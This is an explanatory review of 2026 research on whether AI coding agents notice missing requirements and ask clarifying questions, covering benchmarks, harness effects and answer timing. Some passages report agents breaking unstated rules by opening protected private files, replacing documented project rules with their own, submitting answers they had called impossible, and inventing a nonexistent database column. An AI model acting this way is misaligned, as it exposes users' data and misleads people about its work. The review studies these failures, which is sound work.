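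Under the strong prompt, which encouraged questions the most, Claude Sonnet 4 missed fewer necessary questions and asked fewer needless ones, so the prompt improved its judgement and didn't just make it ask more. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, encouragement mostly replaced missed questions with needless ones. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly every issue under the moderate and strong prompts, complete or not. Deepseek-v2 asked less when the prompt encouraged it more, which is hard to explain.

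Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any prompt. To include it in the experiment that required questions, the team had to add a phase in which it could only write questions.

Even the best result here may overstate how well a model notices what is missing. As with AmbiK's paired kitchen tasks, a model could do well just by asking whenever the text is short. Long issues that lack one crucial detail would be a harder test. But in some cases counted as "missed" questions, the model may have sensibly decided to look at the code instead, as with InheritDocstrings.

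*CONTRA* (2026) presents a way of selecting questions for coding agents and reports that methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. One method it criticises is a two-agent system that its developers tested on similar issues.

### Reading the code before asking

The models also differed in what they asked. Llama 3.1 asked 2.6 questions per issue on average, and some were too general to be useful, such as whether there were any known workarounds. Deepseek-v2 asked 4.6, often about details of the code that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know. Claude Haiku 3.5 used the same three-question template for every issue.

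According to Vijayvargiya and colleagues, both Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as exactly how the program failed. Qwen 3 Coder and Deepseek-v2 asked immediately, and the code contained the answers to some of their questions.

To measure how much each agent learned, the team used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They took the distance between the numbers for the shortened issue and those for everything the agent knew after asking. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with an average of 4.0 questions, and Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179 with 6.0, so Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from a third fewer questions.

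This supports the idea that agents should search before they ask, but it isn't a fair test of it. Qwen 3 Coder wouldn't otherwise have asked any questions, so it was required to write them before doing anything else and couldn't explore first. Deepseek-v2 could explore first, but it was much weaker at programming. The ordinary prompt also suggested asking first, so the Claude Sonnet models did better by departing from it. A cleaner experiment would have one model ask before exploring in half of the issues and after exploring in the other half. The distance measure is also flawed because it gives a trivial detail as much weight as one the solution depends on.

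### Newer models in four harnesses

Huang and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, varying both the model and the harness. They adapted 48 tasks that agents carry out with software tools, such as setting permissions on a directory, transcribing audio and scheduling a meeting. Each task has one complete version and six deficient ones. In the deficient versions, information about the goal (what to produce), the context (which data and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) is either ambiguous or missing.

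In the complete version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must provide "a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with a missing goal, the agent learns where the file is and what it must not touch, but not what to do.

The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times on each version, for 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task without breaking a rule in 76.5% of runs. The table gives the results for the deficient versions.

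| Deficiency | Asked | Finished | Finished within the rules | Estimate if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13% | 26% | 25% | 32% |
| Missing goal | 32% | 14% | 13% | 37% |
| Ambiguous context | 12% | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| Missing context | 16% | 21% | 19% | 29% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 6% | 72% | 34% | 37% |
| Missing constraint | 5% | 78% | 0% | 3% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is a calculation. For each run, let C be 1 if the agent asked something and 0 if it didn't, and let J be 1 if it finished within the rules and 0 if it didn't. Let F be the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated outcome is

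(1 − C)J + CF.

In this estimate, runs without a question keep their actual result, and runs with one get the result that complete instructions would have produced. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 32% of runs. Nearly all of those runs failed, but the same agents succeeded about 80% of the time on the same tasks with complete instructions. Answers would therefore have raised the overall success rate by about 24 percentage points. The estimate is generous because it assumes that an answer supplies everything the agent lacks and ignores any rules the agent broke before asking.

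Agents asked most often when the instructions left out the goal and least often when they left out a prohibition. A missing goal is obvious because the agent can't begin without one, but nothing in the task shows that a prohibition is missing. In those cases, the agents usually finished the job and broke the unstated rule.

The score of zero for missing constraints is harsh. In the complete version of the scheduling task, the instruction forbids access to protected profiles, and the tool descriptions warn that two of the tools expose private data. The missing-constraint version removes the ban and the warnings and tells the agent to use any validation material that looks useful, so an agent that opens the protected files is following instructions. The result shows why users should state their prohibitions, but it is weak evidence that the agents were careless. The ambiguous-constraint version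 is a better test of the agents because it still tells them not to retrieve anything clearly secret. The agents asked for clarification in only 6% of those runs and broke the rules in more than half.

In a closer look at one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the agent took steps towards an alternative goal in 73% of runs where the goal was ambiguous. When the goal was missing, it asked the user, left the task unfinished and broke no rules in 39% of runs. In another 40%, it did the same without asking, so an unfinished task doesn't mean that the agent stopped to consult the user.

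The choice of harness affected the number of questions more than the choice of model did, mainly because of NullClaw, where agents asked in 27% of the deficient runs, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model asked in 47% of deficient runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19%). A figure for how often a model asks therefore means little unless the harness is named. Ji and colleagues, who studied operations tasks, also found a harness effect.

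Some of the extra questions in NullClaw were probably unnecessary, because agents there also asked about six percentage points more often when the instructions were complete. The low rate in Codex may be partly because the researchers ran it in a non-interactive mode, which is meant for running without a user present.

### When the user doesn't know either

Asking can't help if the user doesn't know the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. They first sampled 100 conversations from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding-agent sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. In 56% of the conversations, the first instruction left out something important that the task turned out to need. Users later added useful requirements, and annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of them from evidence it already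 had, including errors and results from its own earlier work.

An incomplete first message isn't necessarily a mistake. The sampled conversations contained 17 user messages on average. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues, who analyzed 11,579 other sessions and found that developers rarely specify a task up front and instead refine their requests as they go. These developers might not welcome a long list of questions at the start, because they may not have decided the answers yet.

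Liu and colleagues then built TiGanEval, a set of 64 programming and research tasks in which the user doesn't know some of the requirements or is wrong about them, but the project contains the evidence. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries payments. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The agent could question a simulated user, but when the user didn't know the answer, it told the agent to look in the project.

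Each task has five requirements, and the first instruction covers at most two. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these partial instructions than with complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64% to 11%. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro did best on the partial instructions, at 28%, down from 81%. The drop looks especially steep because success meant meeting all five requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol still met 49% of the individual requirements, down from 89% with complete instructions.

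The models inferred some of the missing requirements. When they were told to follow the instruction literally, the share of requirements they met at the first attempt was 16 to 34 percentage points lower. But a plan mode, in which the agent had to investigate the project and write a plan before editing anything, didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested with it. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

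The researchers also examined 100 failed runs from all the models they tested, including four small ones. In 25 of these runs, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, it ran a check whose output showed the problem but never fixed it. Asking the user more questions would probably have prevented few of these failures. The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it handles missing requirements, because on some tasks reading the logs is the better response.

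### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, illustrates a misunderstood task with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI kept this advice in the October 2025 version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, also lists a guideline that the assistant should state its assumptions, which would rule out most silent guesses.

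The advice for agents favours acting more strongly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. Together, these statements resemble the cost rule, but they don't specify how likely or how serious a mistake must be before the agent should ask.

The behaviour of OpenAI's models in AM-Bench doesn't fit this advice well. GPT-5.6 Sol asked in about 3% of the runs with a deficient constraint, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in under 1%. Both asked more often about goals and context, although it was the constraints that protected credentials and private data.

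Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that the company trains its model Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same.

### Questions from agents in everyday use

The same publication reports how often Claude Code stops to ask, based on about 500,000 sessions with a user present. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the findings. A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

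Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for these stops, and only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which may sometimes also fill a gap in the instruction. Other stops were to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), to request passwords or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

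Users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code suggest that it also failed to ask some necessary questions. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users were presumably providing information that the agent should have asked for, though others may have been correcting ordinary errors.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark results, because the benchmark researchers knew that something was missing, while the usage data include many requests that needed no clarification. A rate of 16.4% could be too high or too low, depending on how many of the requests had a gap that mattered. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Claude Code's plan mode may affect how often it asks. The data also cover only one company's product.

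Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change. Some users will have deliberately left the remaining planning decisions, roughly 30%, to the agent, but others may not have realised that there was a decision to make.

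## Do coding agents notice gaps that appear only after work has begun?

Leading coding agents in early 2026 usually missed gaps that appeared only after work had begun. On a test built around such gaps, the best model passed 91% of database tasks and 69% of software tasks when it had full information, but 39% and 9% when it had to work out for itself what to ask. The best models of late 2026 do far better on the same test. In a separate experiment, answers generally helped most when they arrived in the first few steps, but on most software tasks even a late answer was better than none.

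### Tasks with hidden blockers

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues shortened software issues, an agent could often tell from the first message that details were missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses gaps that mostly appear during the work. It takes 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real changes to large bodies of code, and 150 from BIRD, in which an agent turns a plain-English question into a query in the database language SQL. Annotators rewrote each task to contain three to five blockers, which are gaps that the agent can't close by exploring and must ask about. The 300 tasks have 1,131 blockers in all.

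About 42% of the blockers are missing information. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions. In one task, the request is for statistics about schools in northern California, but the schools named are in the south. The software tasks have similar gaps. In one, the agent is required to show only the strongest confidence rating for each security flaw, but also to keep every rating.

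A blocker must have a single exact answer that the agent can neither guess nor find. The annotators could leave out a colour code or a timeout in milliseconds, but not the number of times a program should retry a failed request, because an experienced developer would guess three. They also removed the project's history of past changes, which might have contained the answer. A blocker must also be realistic, arise naturally from the task, make the result wrong if the agent ignores it, and not be given away by the answer to another blocker.

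The team then ran models on the tasks and kept a task only if the reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking anything, and at least one model came close to a 90% pass rate when given all the answers. Each task also went through five or six rounds of human review. As a result, the agent has to explore to notice the gaps, but exploring never fills them. In the tasks of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the user didn't know the answer, and the project's own logs and files contained it.

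### How the simulated human answers

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which runs on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The model has a list of the task's blockers, their answers and several ways of asking about each. If a question targets one of the blockers, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question about several blockers at once gets at most one answer, and a broad question about the topic gets none.

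When checked against human judgements, 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, but it rejected about 9% of the relevant ones. An agent can rephrase a rejected question, but it may instead accept the rejection and stop asking. A real colleague would probably respond to a vague question by asking which part was unclear.

To score the questions, Elfeki and colleagues count two things. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. Their measure, Ask-F1, combines the two:

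Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four of the 50 questions were relevant, so its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%, which would reward an agent for asking the user too many questions. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with six questions, its Ask-F1 would be 73%.

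When every relevant question resolves a new blocker, the formula simplifies to twice the number of blockers resolved, divided by the number of questions plus the number of blockers. One more question then raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a blocker is more than half the current score, so an agent with an Ask-F1 of 60% should ask any question with more than a 30% chance of being relevant. Ask-F1 applies this threshold to every gap, whereas the cost rule would allow more wasted questions when a wrong guess could do serious harm.

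### What happened when models had to decide

Elfeki and colleagues ran four leading models of the time in SWE-agent, a harness that researchers often use. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed, full information | Passed, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
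| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
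| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

With full information, the models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, the best pass rates were 39.3% on the database tasks and 9.4% on the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that the software tasks were harder because models know so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a plausible one. A missing definition is more obvious in a database with its own terms and business rules.

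These pass rates are low partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on about 36% of tasks, close to its actual pass rate of 39.3%. On a task with only one blocker, an agent with the same recall would resolve it in 61% of attempts.

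The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4 on the database tasks, but the model passed 17.3% of them. It must have asked about everything on some tasks and little or nothing on most of the others, so few of its runs had a recall close to the 23% average.

Elfeki and colleagues chose tasks that models could pass with full information but hardly ever without asking, so models that didn't ask well were bound to score much lower when information was missing. In everyday work, an agent can often find a missing detail in the code or make an assumption that the user is happy with. Some of the contradictions are also stranger than most real requests, such as a query for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. The results measure how well an agent handles several gaps at once when it can't guess the missing details, not how often ordinary coding tasks go wrong.

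Every task also has blockers, so the test can't measure how often an agent interrupts someone whose request was complete. Precision only partly makes up for this, since it counts irrelevant questions on tasks where the agent needed to ask at least three others.

### Could the agents have asked at the start?

To check that the gaps emerge during the work, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and ask_human but took away its other tools, so it could not inspect the database, read the business rules or run a query. Its recall fell to 11%, from a reported 63% with all its tools (61% in the table above). Recall fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request.

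The other gaps may still be visible in the request, as "quick pit stops" is plainly vague. But the database's documentation might define the term, so an agent should look there before bothering a person. Without the means to look, the agent may have assumed that a definition existed. The result therefore depends on when this model asks as much as on where the gaps are, and the team tested only one model on one kind of task.

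Still, a harness that lets the agent ask questions only before it has looked at anything would miss most of these blockers.

### Different ways to fail

Elfeki and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong. The model gave nearly the same labels when it repeated the exercise, though consistent labels can still be wrong. The team reviewed random samples by hand and adjusted the definitions until they found no systematic disagreement.

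The GPT models tended to form a wrong belief and act on it without noticing a gap. Asked to find mentorship badges in a database, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another run, the model used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent stable economic conditions, even though, according to the documentation, no such column existed. Access to ask_human barely changed the pattern of failures, since these models seldom identified anything to ask about.

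Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 per task, but nearly two thirds were irrelevant, often because they were too broad. The answers still helped it act. Without ask_human, the researchers recorded 28 failures in which Gemini explored but never took the decisive step, such as running the query, and 19 in which it used a tool wrongly. With ask_human, these fell to three and 14. Because stalling almost disappeared, wrong tool use rose from 38% to 82% of such failures, which Elfeki and colleagues describe as a shift from stalling to acting incorrectly. Access to ask_human didn't have this benefit on the software tasks.

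Claude Opus 4.6 used up to five times as many tokens as other models while exploring, and sometimes wrote that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short summary for a general audience, reports that Claude recognised it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", in which an agent pursues the wrong aim or makes something up. That is nine runs out of 20, all nine from the condition in which Claude couldn't ask questions. With ask_human available, the figure was eight out of 20. An agent that knows it is stuck should be easier to improve than one that doesn't, but the finding rests on very few cases. On software tasks, Claude's main problem with questions was that it asked more than any other model and about three quarters of them were irrelevant.

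### Commercial harnesses and newer models

SWE-agent's instructions tell the model that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial harnesses and found that some strongly discouraged or even prevented questions once the agent had begun to write code. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 3%.

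Stronger instructions about asking raised these figures to 53% and 15%. One instruction that helped Claude Code was that even an implicit answer in the code wasn't good enough. That policy is right for HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer, but in an ordinary project it would make the agent ask about things it could easily look up.

Newer models have made much of the original result out of date. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the current ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3%, and GPT-5.3-Codex has 4.3%. All five ran in SWE-agent.

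The scores appear to be pass rates over both kinds of task, but they aren't fully comparable with those in the paper, where the combined rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was only 24%. Something other than the model must have changed. Within the ranking, though, the best score is twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, and the leaders must be resolving all the blockers in most tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored no better than Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol no better than GPT-5.5, so a more capable model doesn't automatically ask better questions. Some of the improvement may come from training aimed at this kind of test, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public and the paper explains how to train on them.

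### Rewarding good questions

Elfeki and colleagues tried such training themselves on Qwen3 32B, an open model of moderate size. They used reinforcement learning, as Ramrakhya and colleagues did with their household robot. The model received

- 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker,
- −0.1 points for each question that was irrelevant or repeated a resolved one, and
- up to 1 point at the end, equal to the share of blockers it had asked about.

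They trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of either kind.

| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained on the same kind | Trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% | 30% |
| Database | Passed | 11% | 24% | Not stated |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% | 12% |
| Software | Passed | 1% | 7% | Not stated |

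The pass rates rose even though the reward included nothing for passing, because the model obtained more of the information it needed. However, with only 30 test tasks, the gain amounts to only about four database tasks and two software tasks.

Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than just which details database tasks tend to omit. But all the tasks have three to five blockers and the same simulated human, so a model that learned to ask several narrow questions on every task would also do better on both kinds.

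The reward does favour frequent questions. In a task with four blockers, a question that hits a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the chance of a hit is above about 15%. To find out whether the trained model has learned to recognise gaps or only to ask several questions per task, researchers could test it on tasks with no missing information, with ask_human still available. If it has learned to recognise gaps, it should ask few questions there.

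### When an answer arrives too late

A question that comes up halfway through a task may be less useful than the same question at the start, because the agent has already built on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by controlling when the answer arrived. They used 84 instructions from three sources, each with some information removed:

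- 36 tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas, in which an agent calls online services and usually needs six to 20 actions,
- 30 office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, and
- 18 code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

The missing information concerned the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or the context. The researchers first ran each model three times on the complete instruction to find its usual number of actions. They then gave it the incomplete instruction and inserted the missing information as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measures how much the information helps at each point, not whether an agent would ask for it.

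The team ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on only the tool-use tasks, for 6,048 runs in total. A case is one model on one instruction, and the table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table omits context because there were few cases, and omits constraints in the first two sources because even complete instructions made little or no difference there.

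| Tasks | Missing | Complete from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use | Input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Office | Goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Office | Input | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Software | Goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
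| Software | Input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Software | Constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

The table only partly supports the three conclusions Gulati and colleagues draw in their abstract: clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, clarifying an input keeps some value until about 50%, and any clarification after the midpoint makes the agent perform worse than it would with none.

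The steep loss for goals comes from the tool-use tasks. In one, the user asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis" and meant CSV, a plain table, but the models chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. After 10% of the run, which is only the first action or two because these runs are so short, the models could easily switch. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all three had finished the job in the wrong format.

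The contrast between goals and inputs is weaker than it looks, because on the tool-use tasks both kinds of answer had lost about three quarters of their early benefit by 30% of the run. An early answer about the goal raised the success rate by 38 percentage points compared with no answer, and that benefit fell to 10 points. For inputs, the benefit fell from 13 points to three. It stayed at three points up to the midpoint, which corresponds to about one case out of 28.

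On the software tasks, late answers about the goal, an input or a constraint were clearly better than none. When models received the missing goal 90% of the way through a run, they succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% when they never received it. The claim that late answers do harm is based mostly on missing inputs in tool-use tasks, where models succeeded in 25% of cases with an answer at the 90% point and 33% without one, a difference of about two cases. The body of the paper is more cautious than the abstract, concluding that earlier answers are better but that there is no sharp cutoff.

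The software results are noisy too. Runs that received an answer about an input 10% of the way through always succeeded, while runs with complete instructions from the start succeeded only 83% of the time. That difference can hardly be a real effect. Some of the software tasks also took a model only one action, so all five answers arrived at the same moment, which makes timing look less important than it is.

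### Why late answers may matter less in code

The researchers explain the loss of value with a simple model. At time t, let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Then

value of an answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

If half of what the agent has done depends on the missing detail, an answer can be worth at most half of what it was worth initially. This assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, such as sending an e-mail or deleting the only copy of a branch. But a coding agent can usually rewrite a file, which may be why late answers still helped with software.

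Even when a late answer lets the agent complete the task, the agent has wasted work. Gulati and colleagues counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before receiving the answer and it didn't appear in runs with complete instructions. On the software tasks, the average rose from 0.7 wasted actions when the answer came after 10% of the run to 10.4 when it came after 90%. On the office tasks, the wasted share rose from zero to 22%. Some of these actions may have been useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits.

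In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found few of the gaps until it had examined the database. This result would conflict with advice to ask within the first 10% of a run. Reading a file or a table doesn't commit the agent to anything, so it could explore for as long as necessary and ask before the first change that depends on the answer. The percentage of the run completed is a poor guide to when to ask, because it doesn't distinguish reading from writing.

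Gulati and colleagues also let three models choose when to ask, in 300 sessions on office tasks. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. But their finding about the best time to ask about goals comes mainly from the tool-use tasks. On the office tasks, an answer about the goal made no clear difference whenever it arrived. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although Claude asked later and less often.

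## How much of a missing specification can a coding agent recover before it builds?

Coding agents that question a client before they build can recover between half and two thirds of the performance they lose when a request is incomplete. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from two models that were run without questions, with questions, and with the complete requirements. Even with questions, the best of the nine models tested delivered only 67 of 100 programs. The agents stopped asking before they had heard all the requirements, and they got some things wrong in the build that they could explain correctly.

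### A hundred freelance jobs

The 100 tasks come from software jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The client paid at least $4,000 in total for each job. GPT-6 Astra read each client's first request and the later messages between client and freelancer, then listed the requirements that mattered for delivery. There are 512 requirements, three to seven per task. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency.

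The coding agent starts with the incomplete request and a workspace containing some files. It can inspect the files and ask a simulated client, who has the complete requirements, any number of questions. The client answers only what it is asked, and if the agent asks for the whole specification, the client tells it to pick a topic first. A supervisor model checks each answer before the agent sees it. The supervisor sent back 561 of 4,418 answers for revision, which corrected a false answer in 46% of those cases and introduced an error in 3%.

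When the agent decides it knows enough, the software copies everything the agent has learned into two separate runs. In one, the agent builds the program without further help, and the task counts as delivered only if the program passes every hidden test. In the other, the agent answers a question about each requirement, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. A judge model gives one point for a correct answer, half a point for one that leaves out something important, and nothing for a wrong one. The runs have to be separate because a question about refunds would remind the builder of the refund rule.

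Delivery rates ranged from 39% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 67% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates don't measure the share of real Upwork jobs that the models could take over, because Li and colleagues replaced the clients' accounts and live systems with local stand-ins and excluded design work that tests can't judge. GPT-6 Astra helped write the requirements, the tests and the reference programs, which may have favoured it. Its lead over Claude Opus 5, at 63%, is well within the margin of error.

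### What the answers were worth

Two of the cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, attempted all the tasks under three conditions.

| Model | Measure | No questions | Questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks delivered | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Requirements built correctly | 38% | 83% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Score on the requirement questions | 41% | 72% | 93% |
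| GLM-5.3 Flash | Tasks delivered | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Requirements built correctly | 36% | 78% | 91% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Score on the requirement questions | 35% | 73% | 96% |

Li and colleagues report that questions closed 62.3% of the gap for Luna. The gap is the difference between delivering 6% of tasks with no questions and 75% with complete requirements, so

share of the gap closed = (49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43 / 69 = 62.3%.

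For Flash, the same sum gives 34 / 66, or 51.5%.

After asking questions, Luna still failed 51 tasks. With complete requirements, it failed 25, so about half of the remaining failures were due to missing information. The proportion was nearly the same for Flash, which failed 61 tasks after asking and 29 with complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra was not run with complete requirements, so it is unclear how many of its 33 failures came from missing information.

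Without asking questions, both models still built more than a third of the requirements correctly by inferring them from the request and the files. But almost none of their programs succeeded, because a task has about five requirements and a program must satisfy all of them.

The agents had instructions to ask about missing details, including specific ones such as the program's expected inputs and outputs. The test therefore measures how much asking helps, not whether agents choose to ask. Many agents didn't ask when Vijayvargiya and colleagues withheld details from software issues. Asking helped much more before coding than during it. When the agents could alternate between asking and coding, Luna delivered only 26% of tasks and Flash 13%.

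A real client might be more or less helpful than the simulated one. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared simulated users with real users of coding agents. One simulator was given a list of the real user's goals, and a judge model rated its replies only 25.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones. It also tended to state all the goals in its first few messages. The simulated Upwork client's rules prevent that, but they may make the client more reticent than a person paying thousands of dollars for a program. In the original Upwork conversations that added requirements to the first request, an average of 69% of the additions came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

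### Where requirements got lost

An agent can fail to learn of a requirement, misunderstand it or build it wrongly. The first failure was common. The agents could ask unlimited questions, but they stopped when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These percentages understate the information the agents had, because they exclude requirements disclosed without an important clause, and the agents could infer others from the files.

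Outright misunderstandings were rare. When the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases and incompletely in another 2% to 15%.

The models made more errors when building. The last two columns below divide the requirements that failed their tests by whether the same model had explained them correctly in the question run. Both columns show shares of all 512 requirements, calculated from Li and colleagues' results.

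| Model | Tasks delivered | Explained correctly, built wrongly | Not explained correctly, built wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 6.4% | 11.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 6.1% | 12.1% |
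| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 7.8% | 15.4% |

The models failed about equally often on requirements they could explain, so nearly all the difference between the best and the worst comes from requirements they couldn't fully explain. As a result, GPT-6 Astra had correctly explained about two thirds of the requirements it failed, compared with one third for GLM-5.3 Flash. If this pattern continues, better questions will help the strongest models less and less.

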